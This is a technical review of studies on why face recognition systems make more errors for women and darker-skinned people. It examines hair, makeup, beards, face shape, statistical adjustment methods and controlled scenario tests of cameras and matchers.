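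A single d′ also doesn't show that removing makeup had opposite effects on the two error rates. Without makeup, women's mated scores rose, which lowers their FNMR, but their non-mated scores rose too, which raises their FMR. The researchers had expected non-mated scores to fall, because they thought similar makeup makes different women look alike. The scores may have risen because the filter removed pairs with makeup in only one picture, which may score low whoever is in them. It removed 62% of the Caucasian women's pictures in MORPH, so nearly half of all random pairs before filtering would have been of this kind. This explanation probably doesn't apply to the Asian web pictures, because the filter kept only 2% of them and almost every original pair therefore had makeup in both pictures. The women whose bare faces passed the filter may also have been more alike in age or in something else.

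The makeup labels are the weakest part of the study. They came from one commercial classifier, Microsoft's Face API, which labels eye makeup and lip makeup as present or absent and has no category for foundation. It flagged well over half of the Caucasian women's mugshots but only 58 of the 5,782 mugshots of African-American women, or 1%. A sixtyfold difference within one mugshot collection suggests that the classifier misses makeup on darker skin, though customs may also differ. Albiero and colleagues compared the expression labels with Notre Dame's own records and looked through some of the pose labels, but they describe no check of the makeup labels. They left African-American women out of the makeup test because so few of their pictures were labelled as showing makeup, so the test doesn't show whether makeup has an effect for this group.

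With all the conditions applied together, only the African-American part of MORPH still had enough women, and the gap there was 1.48 instead of 1.62. However, the hair filter checked only the forehead, and long hair mostly covers the ears and the sides of the face.

### Equal amounts of visible face

*Is Face Recognition Sexist?* (Albiero and Bowyer, 2020) treats the whole visible face as the covariate. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (Albiero, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to makeup, a commercial matcher, a network trained on equal numbers of women and men, and Asian-Celeb, a large set of web photographs. The full procedure has four steps.

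1. Software labels every pixel of each aligned picture as face (skin, eyebrows, eyes, ears, nose and mouth) or as something else, such as hair, a hat or the neck.
2. For every pixel position, the researchers calculate the share of women's pictures that show face there. This map of shares is the female heatmap. In all pictures of both sexes, they mask the area outside its 10% level, where women's pictures seldom show face.
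3. They pair each woman's picture with the man's picture whose visible face overlaps most with hers, measured by intersection over union.
4. From these pictures they select sets in which equal numbers of women's and men's pictures carry the makeup label.

Before these steps, the face tended to take up 25% to 45% of the image for women in MORPH and 45% to 70% for men. Hair accounts for most of the difference, and men's longer chins for some of it. After the third step, the share of images in which a given pixel showed face generally differed by less than 5 percentage points between women and men. The steps removed much of the data, as the counts for the Caucasian part of MORPH show.

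| Stage | Pictures of women | Women | Pictures of men | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10,941 | 2,798 | 35,276 | 8,835 |
| Equal visible face | 4,730 | 2,095 | 4,730 | 2,799 |
| Equal makeup labels | 2,702 | 1,458 | 2,702 | 1,863 |

In the original pictures, women had a higher FNMR than men with every matcher and in every dataset. When the visible face was equalised, women's FNMR in MORPH fell to the same level as men's or slightly lower, for both racial groups. Balancing makeup lowered it further for Caucasian women. On Asian-Celeb, both steps narrowed the gap, but women's FNMR stayed higher. Albiero and colleagues suspect that web photographs contain other differences they could not isolate. Celebrities also wear more makeup than people in mugshots, and balancing with a yes/no makeup label does not equalise the amount worn.

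This is considerably better evidence than the 2020 filters gave. The matchers were the same before and after, so the change must come from the pictures. The result also agrees with a pattern Albiero and Bowyer noticed across their datasets, in which the gap in mated scores was largest where the sexes differed most in how much of the face was visible and smallest where they differed least.

However, besides equalising hair, the steps select which pictures of women remain. More than half of the 10,941 were dropped, presumably because no man's picture was close enough to pair with them, and these are likely to be the pictures in which hair covers the largest part of the face. The remaining women resemble men in how much face they show, so their low FNMR may not carry over to the others, even if the others tied their hair back.

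Another difficulty is that masking gives the network pictures unlike those it was trained on. It also removes jaw and ear pixels that are visible mainly in men's pictures, so part of the gap may have closed because men's scores fell. Scores taken after masking but before pairing would separate the effects of the two steps. Albiero and colleagues report similar results with other masking levels, so the finding is less likely to depend on the 10% figure.

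The procedure also matches single pictures rather than pairs. Suppose a woman has one picture with her hair down and one with it tied back, and each is perfectly matched to a picture of a man. The matches may be two different men, each with the same short hair in all his pictures. The amount of visible face is then equal across the sexes overall, but only the woman has a mated pair in which that amount changes. Matching whole pairs, as some of the brightness studies did, would avoid this.

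The last subset is also small. It has 2,702 pictures of 1,863 men, so at most 839 of the men have a second picture to match against. At an FNMR of 1%, a comparison between the sexes may depend on a few false non-matches.

The contribution of each factor can depend on which is equalised first. Suppose that FNMR is 1% when neither hair nor makeup differs between two pictures, 2% when one of them differs and 5% when both do. If both differ in all of women's pairs and in none of men's, women's FNMR is 4 points higher. Equalising hair first removes 3 points of this gap and leaves 1 for makeup, while equalising makeup first removes 3 and leaves 1 for hair. Albiero and colleagues always equalised visible face first, so the modest further change from makeup does not show that makeup matters less. Reversing the order on the same pictures would be an easy check.

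Albiero and Bowyer interpret women's worse mated scores as a bias in the test data instead of the training data. This interpretation is partly fair to the developer. But hairstyle mediates the effect of sex on error, and women at a passport gate have the same hairstyles as the women in the test. For the operator, the result is most useful for predicting that asking people to pull their hair back would reduce women's false rejections.

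A change of hairstyle may also mislead people who check the software's results. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reports that some of the 104 participants in an experiment rejected genuine pictures of a suspect because the hairstyle had changed, but this was observed informally and not measured.

### Why women's false matches stayed higher

Women's false match rate (FMR), however, remained higher than men's in most comparisons after the researchers equalised visible face. They proposed that women's faces really are more alike than men's.

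Albiero and Bowyer first tested this with principal component analysis, which describes a set of faces as combinations of a few standard patterns, or "eigenfaces". Sets with more varied faces require more patterns. Capturing 95% of the variation among Caucasian faces in MORPH took 187 patterns for women and 222 for men. For African-Americans it took 229 and 287. In the Notre Dame portraits, women's faces took slightly more patterns than men's, 82 against 80. When the researchers drew a MORPH subset with as few people as Notre Dame and the same young ages, they got a similar result. The difference between men and women therefore depends on who is in the sample, and may be small or absent among young adults.

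They also selected men whose faces fitted the common patterns well. For Caucasians, these men's non-mated scores moved closer to women's, as the explanation predicts. But men still had lower scores when the two sexes needed about the same number of patterns, so variation measured in this way accounts for only part of the gap. This measure also includes anything that changes the pixels, such as beards inside the masked area.

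The 2021 study replaced eigenfaces with cluster analysis. For each person, it used the matcher's feature vector from the one image showing the most face. The procedure starts with each person as a separate cluster and merges the closest clusters step by step, measuring the distance between two clusters by their most distant members. In MORPH, women's clusters began to merge at smaller distances than men's, and the difference was largest for African-Americans, who also had the largest gap in FMR.

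This agreement is almost automatic, because the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 × (1 − s), where s is their ArcFace similarity score. That women's vectors lie closer together and that their non-mated scores are higher are therefore the same finding. The analysis describes how the network represents women, but the cause could be the faces, the training or both.

Two networks processed the same Asian-Celeb pictures. With ArcFace, women and men formed clusters at similar distances. With the network trained on equal numbers of women and men, the order reversed slightly, and so did the gap in FMR. If women's faces were inherently more alike by a fixed amount, changing the network should not reverse the result. Web photographs are noisy and the reversal was small, but the reversal is evidence against treating the similarity as a property of faces alone.

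Measuring the faces directly avoids the circularity. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* used 3D scans of 583 women and 480 men, on which two people marked the outer corners of the eyes, the bridge of the nose and the chin. It then tested three differences separately.

- Wider and narrower faces of the same sex had much the same scores.
- Men's face heights vary more than women's, with a standard deviation of 6.6 mm against 5.6 mm. Reducing the men's figure to 5.9 mm left the gap unchanged.
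- Pairing 464 pictures of each sex by the ratio of width to height left it unchanged as well.

These results weaken the case for face shape, though less than they seem to. Software rescales faces to a standard size before the network processes them, so absolute width could hardly have mattered. The height test removed the two most extreme pictures 21 times, and discarding 42 pictures is too few to change the average similarity of the rest by much. The ratio of width to height is the best of the three tests, but a network also responds to noses, brows, jaws and the distances among them, and women could be more alike in any of these.

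### Beards and matched hair

Men's faces may also be more varied for a network because some men have beards. In *Beard Segmentation and Recognition Bias*, Ozturk, Bezold and colleagues (2023) trained software to outline facial hair and sorted pairs of men in MORPH by how much each picture showed. They set a threshold for each race that gave an overall FMR of 1 in 10,000. When facial hair filled at least 15% of both pictures, the FMR was 4.2 in 10,000 for African-American men and 9.5 in 10,000 for Caucasian men. When one man was clean-shaven and the other had a large beard, the rates were about 0.3 and 0.4 in 10,000, respectively.

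Two heavily bearded Caucasian men are more than nine times as likely to match falsely as two Caucasian men in general. Wu and colleagues found a smaller, fourfold excess for Caucasian women, although the two studies may have used different versions of ArcFace. Men's FMR depends heavily on how many pairs of each kind a dataset contains, and so does any comparison with women. *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced* (2024) makes the same point about comparisons between races, and reports that training on equal numbers of bearded and clean-shaven pictures did not remove the effect.

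*A Comprehensive Study on Face Recognition Biases Beyond Demographics* (2021) had already examined 47 labelled attributes, including hairstyles, in 3.3 million web photographs, but it did not compare the effects of hair between demographic groups. Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues made that comparison in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2023). They removed bald people and people with facial hair from the data. Then they paired each remaining woman's picture with the man's picture whose hair covered the most similar area, and kept the pair only if the overlap exceeded 0.8. They did not use the 2021 study's mask, so it does not complicate their results.

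The table gives d′ between women's and men's scores, where zero means no gap. The second matcher is a network trained on equal numbers of women and men.

| Matcher and pictures | Non-mated, before | Non-mated, after | Mated, before | Mated, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, MORPH Caucasian | 0.246 | 0.185 | 0.208 | 0.004 |
| ArcFace, MORPH African-American | 0.509 | 0.129 | 0.283 | 0.003 |
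| ArcFace, Notre Dame | 0.224 | 0.061 | 0.228 | 0.000 |
| Second matcher, MORPH Caucasian | 0.287 | 0.113 | 0.260 | 0.028 |
| Second matcher, MORPH African-American | 0.410 | 0.085 | 0.375 | 0.042 |
| Second matcher, Notre Dame | 0.204 | 0.023 | 0.261 | 0.091 |

Bhatta and colleagues conclude that the gender gap "largely disappears". The evidence is strong for the non-mated scores of African-Americans. In 1,000 random subsets of the same size from the original data, ArcFace's d′ averaged 0.503 with a standard deviation of 0.019, so the value of 0.129 after equalising is far outside what chance would produce. The result also undermines the earlier claim that biology is the main reason for women's false matches, since three quarters of the difference went away without any adjustment for face shape.

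For Caucasians with ArcFace, the non-mated gap fell by only a quarter, and the new value is less than two standard deviations from the random average. A small d′ can also correspond to a large ratio between false match rates. If scores were normally distributed with equal spread, and the threshold gave men an FMR of 1 in 10,000, African-American women's rate would fall from 6.6 times men's to 1.7 times, and Caucasian women's only from 2.6 times to 2.0 times.

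The mated results look perfect but are much less certain. The Caucasian subset of MORPH has 684 pictures of 522 men, so at most 162 can form a mated pair. In random subsets of that size, ArcFace's mated d′ averaged 0.40, about twice its value in the full data, with a standard deviation of 0.25. With so much noise, even a true gap of zero would usually produce a value of 0.1 or more, so the three results below 0.005 are partly due to luck. Bhatta and colleagues warn that some of these results are based on very few mated pairs. They also argue that chance is a very unlikely explanation because the balanced values lie more than one standard deviation from the random averages. But one standard deviation is a weak test, and the second matcher's mated result for Notre Dame does not pass it.

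Labelling errors affected which men remained in the data. In a check on 100 clean-shaven men of each race, the software correctly labelled 81 of the Caucasians but only 32 of the African-Americans. It rarely missed a beard, so the men who remained were almost certainly clean-shaven. But its errors removed about two thirds of the clean-shaven African-American men, and those who remained may have been younger or better lit than those removed.

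Two different men tend to get a low similarity score when only one has a beard, so removing beards raises men's non-mated scores. Some of the narrowing of the gap between men and women therefore probably came from more false matches among men, which would not reduce false matches among women.

### Face shape as part of sex

People can quickly change their hair, makeup or beard, but not the shape of their face. Albiero and colleagues cite measurements of young white North Americans in which men's faces were on average 15 mm longer and 7 mm wider than women's, and they list such differences among the causes of the gap. If a better study matched women and men on every facial proportion and the remaining difference in FMR vanished, it would be odd to conclude that sex had no effect, because the study would have equalised much of what makes a face look male or female.

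A matcher's network receives only pixels, so sex can affect a score only through something visible in the picture. An analyst who equalises enough visible features will therefore always reduce the gap to zero, whatever the network is like, and there is no natural point at which to stop. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also argue that a practice can be discriminatory precisely because it acts on a feature that helps to constitute a group. On that view, a matcher that fails when hair covers the cheeks treats women worse through a feature that is part of being a woman in their society, and saying that it fails "only because of their hair" does not excuse it.

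This objection has some practical importance because the hair-matched subset contains only 6% of the Caucasian women's pictures in MORPH and 9% of the African-American women's. The subset shows women whose hair covers about as much of the face as a clean-shaven man's does, which is uncommon among the women in these mugshots.

The objection is weaker when the results are used to decide how to fix the errors. A photographer can ask people to tie their hair back but can't change the shape of their faces. If women's faces do vary less in shape, only the developer can reduce the resulting false matches, by building a network that separates those faces better.

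## Adjusting for many covariates with statistical models

Matching works for one or two covariates, but with more, too few pictures remain. The 2021 study that equalised visible face and then makeup kept only a quarter of the Caucasian women's pictures in MORPH. A covariate such as makeup, glasses or a fringe can be present in both pictures of a mated pair, in one or in neither, so each one triples the number of combinations to match, and ten give 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. No dataset is likely to have enough women and men in more than a small fraction of these combinations.

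Regression fits one formula to all the pairs instead of looking for a counterpart to each pair. It estimates the effect of glasses from everyone who wears them, whatever their hair or makeup. It assumes that glasses multiply the odds of an error by the same factor for all these people, unless the analyst adds a term that lets the factor differ. Because of this assumption, the formula produces an estimate even for combinations where one group has no pictures, so the analyst still has to check for overlap.

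### A model of false non-matches

Let p be the probability that a mated pair scores below the threshold. A logistic regression describes the logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p), as a sum of terms:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁·G + β₂·D + β₃·M + β₄·G·D + u

G is 1 for group B and 0 for group A. D is the difference in skin brightness between the two pictures, in units of 20 grey levels. M is 1 if the person wears makeup in only one of them. The last term, u, is a random effect with one value per person, shared across all of that person's pairs. These values follow a bell curve around zero and account for people who are harder or easier to recognise than their covariates would suggest.

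The coefficients below are invented.

| Term | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (β₀) | −5.0 | – | Group A, equal brightness, no change of makeup |
| Group (β₁) | 0.3 | 1.35 | B compared with A, at equal brightness |
| Brightness difference (β₂) | 0.5 | 1.65 | Each 20 grey levels, in group A |
| Makeup change (β₃) | 0.7 | 2.01 | Makeup in only one picture, in either group |
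| Group × brightness (β₄) | 0.2 | 1.22 | Extra factor in group B for each 20 grey levels |

For a group B pair with a difference of 40 grey levels and a change of makeup, the terms add up to −5.0 + 0.3 + 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.4 = −2.6. The error probability is then 1 / (1 + e^2.6), or 6.9%. The same calculation gives these FNMRs for a typical person, whose u is zero.

| Pair | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
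| Equal brightness, no makeup change | 0.67% | 0.90% |
| Equal brightness, makeup change | 1.34% | 1.80% |
| 40 levels apart, no makeup change | 1.80% | 3.56% |
| 40 levels apart, makeup change | 3.56% | 6.91% |

The group coefficient is the effect of group only where D is zero, though it is easy to misread as the overall effect. If the analyst moved the zero point of D to 40 grey levels, the group coefficient would become 0.7, but every prediction would stay the same.

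Readers can also misread the makeup term. The model has no interaction between makeup and group because changing makeup doubles the odds of an error in both groups. But in equally bright pictures, changing makeup also doubles the gap between the groups' error rates, from 0.23 to 0.46 percentage points. An operator who wants to know how many travellers the gate will reject should therefore convert the coefficients into error rates before comparing groups.

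The conversion also has to include the random effect u, because people who are hard to recognise add more errors than people who are easy to recognise take away. If u has a standard deviation of 1, including it raises the average FNMR from 0.67% to 1.1% in the first cell of the table and from 6.9% to 9.7% in the last.

A fitted model can also estimate how much of a gap between groups comes through each path. Ignoring makeup, suppose the two pictures differ by 40 brightness levels in 10% of group A's pairs and 40% of group B's, and are equally bright in the rest. The FNMR for a typical person is then 0.78% in A and 1.96% in B. If B had A's brightness differences, its rate would fall to 1.17%, so brightness accounts for about 0.8 points of the 1.2-point gap, leaving 0.4. The model can't show whether brightness is a confounder or a mediator here.

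An accurate matcher may make too few errors to fit a model like this. Ten thousand pairs at an FNMR of 0.5% contain 50 errors, which is not enough to estimate a dozen coefficients well. Analysts can model the similarity score instead, as Sirotin and Vemury did for the Department of Homeland Security. Every pair then contributes information, but a difference in scores does not necessarily mean a difference in errors.

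### Many pairs from few people

An unusual face or one bad reference photograph may cause failures in many pairs, and those failures are not independent evidence about the person's group. The problem is severe in the dataset described in Colorado State University's *Face Recognition Grand Challenge Study*, which has 134,760 outcomes from only 351 people and three algorithms. The researchers compared 8 pictures of each person with 16 others, which makes 128 pairs from 24 pictures. One blurred picture among the 8 affects 16 pairs.

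A standard formula gives a rough idea of the loss. If each person contributes m pairs, and the outcomes of two pairs from one person have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the overall error rate is larger than for independent pairs by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)·ρ

With 128 pairs and a modest correlation of 0.1, the factor is 13.7. The roughly 45,000 pairs for each algorithm then carry about as much information as 3,300 independent pairs, and a confidence interval calculated as if they were all independent is almost four times too narrow.

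More pictures of the same people make the coefficient more precise for a covariate that varies among one person's pictures, such as brightness. Recorded sex is the same in all of a person's pictures, so the precision of a comparison between women and men depends mainly on the number of people.

The Colorado State researchers also deleted all 384 outcomes for one person, the only one who wore glasses in any of the controlled pictures. The effect of glasses in those pictures would have been indistinguishable from the effect of being that person.

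A random effect for each person accounts for much of this, but pairs that share a picture resemble each other more than the person's other pairs do, so careful modeling also requires a random effect for each picture. A model of false matches needs random effects for both people in the pair.

### The early mixed models

Mixed models combine ordinary coefficients with random effects. In the 2000s, Ross Beveridge, Geof Givens and other computer scientists and statisticians at Colorado State University worked with Jonathon Phillips of NIST to apply these models to face recognition.

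Beveridge (2006), in *Linear and Generalized Linear Models for Analyzing Face Recognition Performance*, describes work on 1,072 people from FERET, an early set of test photographs, with two pictures of each person taken on the same day. The covariates included age, race, makeup, glasses and fringe. One model predicted the chance that an algorithm would rank a person's other picture first among all the candidates. With a simple algorithm based on eigenfaces, the predicted chance was 91.5% for a young white man with no makeup, glasses or fringe, and 88.4% for a woman with the same covariates.

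Beveridge reported that gender was not significant (p = 0.09), but those figures mean that the algorithm missed 8.5% of such men and 11.6% of such women, over a third more. The result is better described as uncertain than as evidence of no difference. The gender estimate is also a direct effect, because the model holds makeup and fringe fixed.

For verification, Beveridge's team recorded whether each person matched at seven thresholds, with false match rates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Each person appeared in the data seven times, so the model included a random effect to account for the repeated measurements.

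The group then studied more difficult pictures of the 351 people described above. In *Factors that Influence Algorithm Performance*, Phillips, Beveridge and colleagues (2009) found that covariates changed verification rates by more than the difference in average performance between the two best algorithms. Hardly any covariate affected all three algorithms in the same way and to the same degree. The effect of sex also differed between algorithms. According to Albiero and colleagues, two were more accurate for the 192 men and the third was more accurate for the 159 women.

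By contrast, Phillips, Beveridge and colleagues (2013), in *Introduction to Face Recognition*, reported that many covariate effects were "universal". The two results are compatible because the later study compared easy, medium and hard tasks rather than different algorithms. They also found that when the algorithm performed well, differences between individual people were the largest source of variation, which is a practical reason to include the random effect with accurate matchers.

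The coefficients themselves are now of historical interest, since all these algorithms predate deep networks.

### Covariates in unconstrained photographs

*An Experimental Evaluation of Covariates Effects on Unconstrained Face Verification* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) extended the study of covariates to deep networks. It summarises an earlier review of work from 2001 to 2008, in which seven studies found men easier to recognise, five found women easier, and six found no difference. It also cites *FRVT 2006* (2010), another mixed-model study, as evidence that moving from indoor to outdoor pictures could reverse a difference between the sexes.

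Lu and colleagues combined the scores of five networks and tested them on two public sets of photographs and video frames, IJB-B and IJB-C. The IJB-B test has 20 million pairs from 1,845 people, and the IJB-C test has 47 million from 3,531. They sorted the pairs by one covariate at a time, and sometimes by two, and drew an accuracy curve for each category instead of fitting a regression.

Recognition was better for men than for women overall, but on IJB-B this depended on age. Accuracy for men peaked between ages 35 and 49 and then fell, while accuracy for women kept rising with age and was higher than for men over 65. A model with one coefficient for sex and one for age would miss this pattern. Capturing it requires an interaction between sex and age, with age treated as a set of categories or a curve.

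The effect of skin tone was harder to describe. Both datasets have six skin tone classes, from light pink to dark brown. On IJB-B, accuracy was highest for the lightest class and generally fell as skin got darker, but it was higher for the darkest class than for every class except the lightest. On IJB-C, accuracy was highest for the lightest class and lowest for the second darkest, with little difference among the other four. A regression with skin tone coded as a number from 1 to 6 would probably show that darker skin lowers accuracy, and its prediction for the darkest class would be wrong.

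This is weak evidence that very dark skin is easier to recognise. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that assigning skin tones is sometimes ambiguous, and they draw no clear conclusion from the differences between the datasets. They sorted people by skin tone without holding lighting or pose fixed, so the darkest class may have had better pictures. The curves also use a separate threshold for each class.

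### Searching through dozens of attributes

In *A Comprehensive Study on Face Recognition Biases Beyond Demographics*, Philipp Terhörst and colleagues applied the one-at-a-time approach to 47 attributes. They tested two networks, ArcFace and FaceNet, on web photographs of more than 9,000 people, using attribute labels from MAAD-Face. The networks had the same architecture and training data but learned in different ways. For each attribute, they compared the FNMR for pictures with and without it. The table shows some results at an FMR of 1 in 1,000.

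| Attribute | ArcFace, with | ArcFace, without | FaceNet, with | FaceNet, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 7.1% | 8.0% | 33.3% | 42.5% |
| Beard | 5.6% | 8.1% | 31.1% | 38.0% |
| Lipstick | 6.4% | 7.9% | 38.4% | 34.5% |
| Black hair | 9.9% | 6.4% | 42.4% | 32.5% |
| Fully visible forehead | 5.5% | 10.0% | 28.3% | 44.3% |
| Necktie | 3.8% | 8.5% | 19.7% | 41.0% |

The necktie has one of the largest effects, although it lies mostly outside the part of the picture that a matcher uses. Terhörst and colleagues suggest that people who wear ties in public tend to appear in well-lit frontal photographs, but they hesitate over this explanation because the result passed their validity check. The check compares random sets of pictures of the same sizes as the "with" and "without" sets, so it shows only whether the difference in set size affects the error rate. It can't detect whether people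 with ties also have better lighting or are mostly men.

The same caution applies to the other rows. People with beards are nearly all men, so comparing people with and without beards partly compares men with women. Lipstick is associated with a lower error rate for ArcFace and a higher one for FaceNet, so it is hard to call lipstick good or bad for recognition in general. *Explaining Bias in Deep Face Recognition via Image Characteristics* (Atzori, Fenu and Marras, 2022) widened the comparison to ten networks and examined makeup, accessories, head orientation and image distortion together with gender, ethnicity and age.

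In *On the “Illusion” of Gender Bias in Face Recognition*, Kurz, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for combinations of attributes that would remove the gap between women and men. They used the same photographs and networks, and the 40 non-demographic MAAD-Face attributes. Each attribute can be present, absent or left open, which gives 3⁴⁰ (about 12 billion billion) combinations, too many to test them all.

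They first merged attributes that often occur together into 27 clusters. One cluster, called "Feminine", contains lipstick, heavy makeup, earrings, rosy cheeks, wavy hair, arched eyebrows and the label "attractive". A search program then required one cluster to be present in both pictures of every pair, or absent from both, and calculated the FNMR for each sex. It kept the requirements that scored best on fairness, accuracy and the number of remaining pairs, added a second requirement to each, and repeated the process.

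The table shows the combination with the smallest gap for each network.

| Network and pairs kept | Mated pairs | FNMR, men | FNMR, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, all | 12.3 million | 6.8% | 7.8% |
| ArcFace, no blond, black or grey hair, not corpulent | 1.2 million | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| FaceNet, all | 12.3 million | 33.3% | 42.7% |
| FaceNet, no grey hair, eyewear or covered forehead, not corpulent | 2.7 million | 40.9% | 41.0% |

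Kurz and colleagues conclude that gender bias probably comes from the way society defines gendered appearance, and not from biology.

### Whether a gap that vanishes has been explained

The search found large sets of pictures in which women and men had equal false non-match rates. Each set had more than a million pairs, so random error in individual pairs is unlikely to explain the equal rates. But equal rates in a selected set do not show that the attributes used to select it caused the original gap.

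With FaceNet, the gap closed mainly because the men's FNMR rose by 7.6 points, while the women's fell by only 1.7. If covered foreheads and glasses had been raising the women's FNMR, removing them should have closed the gap mainly by lowering it.

The ArcFace result is better, since both sexes improved and women improved more. But hair colour is a strange explanation. Excluding black hair removes most Asian and Black people from the data, and excluding grey hair removes many older people. Kurz and colleagues left race and age out of the search, but filtering by hair colour indirectly filters by both. ArcFace makes more errors on black-haired people and fewer on grey-haired people, so the gap between the sexes may have closed because the filter changed the mix of races and ages among the women and men.

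The search is also prone to picking out coincidences, because it tries many subsets and reports those with the smallest gaps. Kurz and colleagues describe no test of the selected subsets on a separate set of people. Their closest substitute was to try each network's ten best combinations on the other network. The ArcFace combinations narrowed FaceNet's gap in all ten cases but closed it in none. The FaceNet combinations narrowed ArcFace's gap in eight cases and widened it in two. This suggests that some of the effect is real and some is specific to the network used in the search.

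If differences in appearance fully explained the gap, it should be small wherever women and men share the relevant attributes, not only in the best subsets. But only 11 of the 41 single-attribute requirements with enough pairs improved ArcFace's fairness score. Requiring a fully visible forehead made the score worse, which is surprising if women's hair is the main problem. Each requirement controls only one attribute and lets the others vary, so these results do not refute the explanation, but they make it much less certain than the paper's title implies.

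The study also fixes the false match rate at 1 in 1,000 and compares false non-matches. The published scores are consistent with a separate threshold for each sex, so they are not evidence that women's higher false match rate at a shared threshold would also disappear.

### Attributes that come with gender

Lipstick and makeup are the most obvious examples of socially defined appearance, but the data were barely sufficient to test their effect. Too few men had the seven "Feminine" attributes to compare women and men who both had them. When both sexes lacked them, the gap for ArcFace grew, and the fairness score, where 1 means equal error rates, fell from 0.96 to 0.71. Judging by how the score relates to the published rates elsewhere, one sex then had roughly three times the FNMR of the other. The size of the increase is very uncertain because only 25,000 of the 12.3 million mated pairs met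 the condition, and a woman whose photograph has none of the seven attributes may be unusual in other ways.

Regression has the same problem with such attributes, but it is harder to see. If two covariates have a correlation of r, the variance of each coefficient in a linear model grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − r²). At a correlation of 0.9 between sex and lipstick, that factor is 5.3, equivalent to losing about four fifths of the data. The software still reports a coefficient for sex, but the estimate depends on the few men who wear lipstick and the women who don't. Merging correlated attributes makes the estimates more stable, but a cluster of lipstick, earrings and makeup is nearly a second label for gender. After Kurz and colleagues merged attributes, the highest correlation between two clusters was still 0.67.

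Beards are simpler, because almost no women have them. If the model includes a term for beards, the coefficient for sex compares women with clean-shaven men. This comparison is meaningful, but it leaves out bearded men, who will also use the passport gate and for whom ArcFace had a lower FNMR than for men in general.

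## Collecting new images under controlled conditions

Matching and regression can't properly adjust for details missing from an archive, such as a person's height or which lamp lit the room. The archive also has no pictures of people whom the camera failed to capture. Researchers can avoid these problems by recruiting volunteers and taking new photographs.

### Scenario tests

*Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors* (Cook, Cuffney and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types of biometric test. A technology test runs algorithms on a fixed set of images, as most of the studies described so far did. An operational test observes a system in real use, where privacy rules limit what testers can learn about the people. A scenario test imitates a real use, such as a border gate, with volunteers in a test hall.

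In a typical scenario test, volunteers report their age, sex and race. Testers measure their skin color with a colorimeter on the day of the test and record their height and whether they wear glasses. Everyone then passes the same cameras under the same lights and follows the machines' instructions. The testers log every attempt, including those that produce no image.

Using a single office removes some confounding, because members of group B can't end up in the dim office more often. But if the lamp and camera suit light skin, dark faces will still be underexposed, and the resulting errors will count as part of the gap. A scenario test therefore comes close to measuring the total effect of group membership with a particular set of equipment.

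Collecting new images also lets researchers count failures to acquire, which can outnumber matching errors. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020) used data from 333 volunteers and 11 face capture systems. Every system failed to capture at least one volunteer, and of the 3,663 images that one per person per system would have produced, only 3,324 existed, so about 9% were missing.

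Even under controlled conditions, testers can't assign race or sex at random. Women arrive with different hair and makeup from men, and older people wear glasses more often. Volunteers may also differ from the travellers they are meant to represent.

Poor scheduling can create a new confounder. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested live face recognition for two British police forces. The 405 volunteers walked through crowds in London and Cardiff past police cameras. The system recognised volunteers under 21 on 84% of their walks, on average, and older volunteers on 90%. But most of the youngest were police cadets who came on the same Saturday, when the street was most crowded. On that day, the system recognised taller people 91% of the time but people shorter than 170 cm only 77% of the time, probably because the crowd hid the shorter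 people from the camera.

Mansfield attributes the age gap to a combination of age, height and crowding. Spreading the cadets over all five test days would have separated age from crowding, but not from height, which is a mediator here since twelve-year-olds are short because of their age.

### One matcher and eleven cameras

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run the main series of scenario tests, called Biometric Technology Rallies, since 2018. Companies supply cameras and matching algorithms, and testers at a facility in Maryland try them in combination.

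Cook, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition*, analysed data from 363 volunteers who had used 11 commercial capture systems. They scored all the images with one leading commercial matcher, so differences between the systems had to come from how each one captured faces. Volunteers with darker skin took longer to use the systems and had lower mated scores. Gender, age, glasses and height also mattered, but skin reflectance had the largest effect and predicted the results better than race did. The researchers estimated reflectance from enrolment photographs, a method that Howard and colleagues later showed to be reasonable only under controlled conditions.

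The effect of skin reflectance on scores was larger for the less accurate capture systems and almost negligible for the most accurate. The faces and the matcher were the same throughout, so this is strong evidence that the camera affects how much dark skin lowers mated scores.

Only the effect of reflectance varied between systems. If very accurate systems left little room for anything to lower their scores, the effects of glasses, height and the other covariates should have shrunk in those systems too. The matcher may still contribute to the reflectance effect, because a different one might have handled the worst cameras' pictures better.

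### From 11 systems to 158

Sirotin and Vemury extended the analysis to 148 combinations of camera and algorithm, using 422 volunteers from the 2019 rally and 560 from 2020. For each combination, they started with a linear model of mated scores that included gender, eyewear, race, eye colour, handedness, age, height and face lightness. They then removed terms in two stages, starting with the lasso, which penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and so shrinks weak ones to zero. The second stage was a stepwise search for the model with the lowest Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that adds a fixed penalty for each coefficient.

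Lightness usually remained in the final models, while race seldom did and never without lightness. The 148 models are not independent, because dozens of combinations share the same volunteers and often the same camera. One dark-skinned volunteer with a bad reference picture could therefore affect many models. The percentages measure how often an effect was detectable, not how large it was, and the same effects would be detectable more often with more volunteers.

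Gender remained as a predictor in fewer than half as many models when the reference pictures came from the same day instead of earlier days. If the cameras or algorithms handled women's faces worse, changing the date of the reference picture should have made little difference. Much of the gender effect therefore probably comes from things that change between days, such as makeup and hair. The drop could exaggerate the role of these changes, because same-day pairs are easier to match, which may shrink any gender gap. The change in the gender coefficient would have been a better measure than the share of models. A test that uses only same-day references would probably understate how often passport gates fail to match women, since passport pictures may be several years old.

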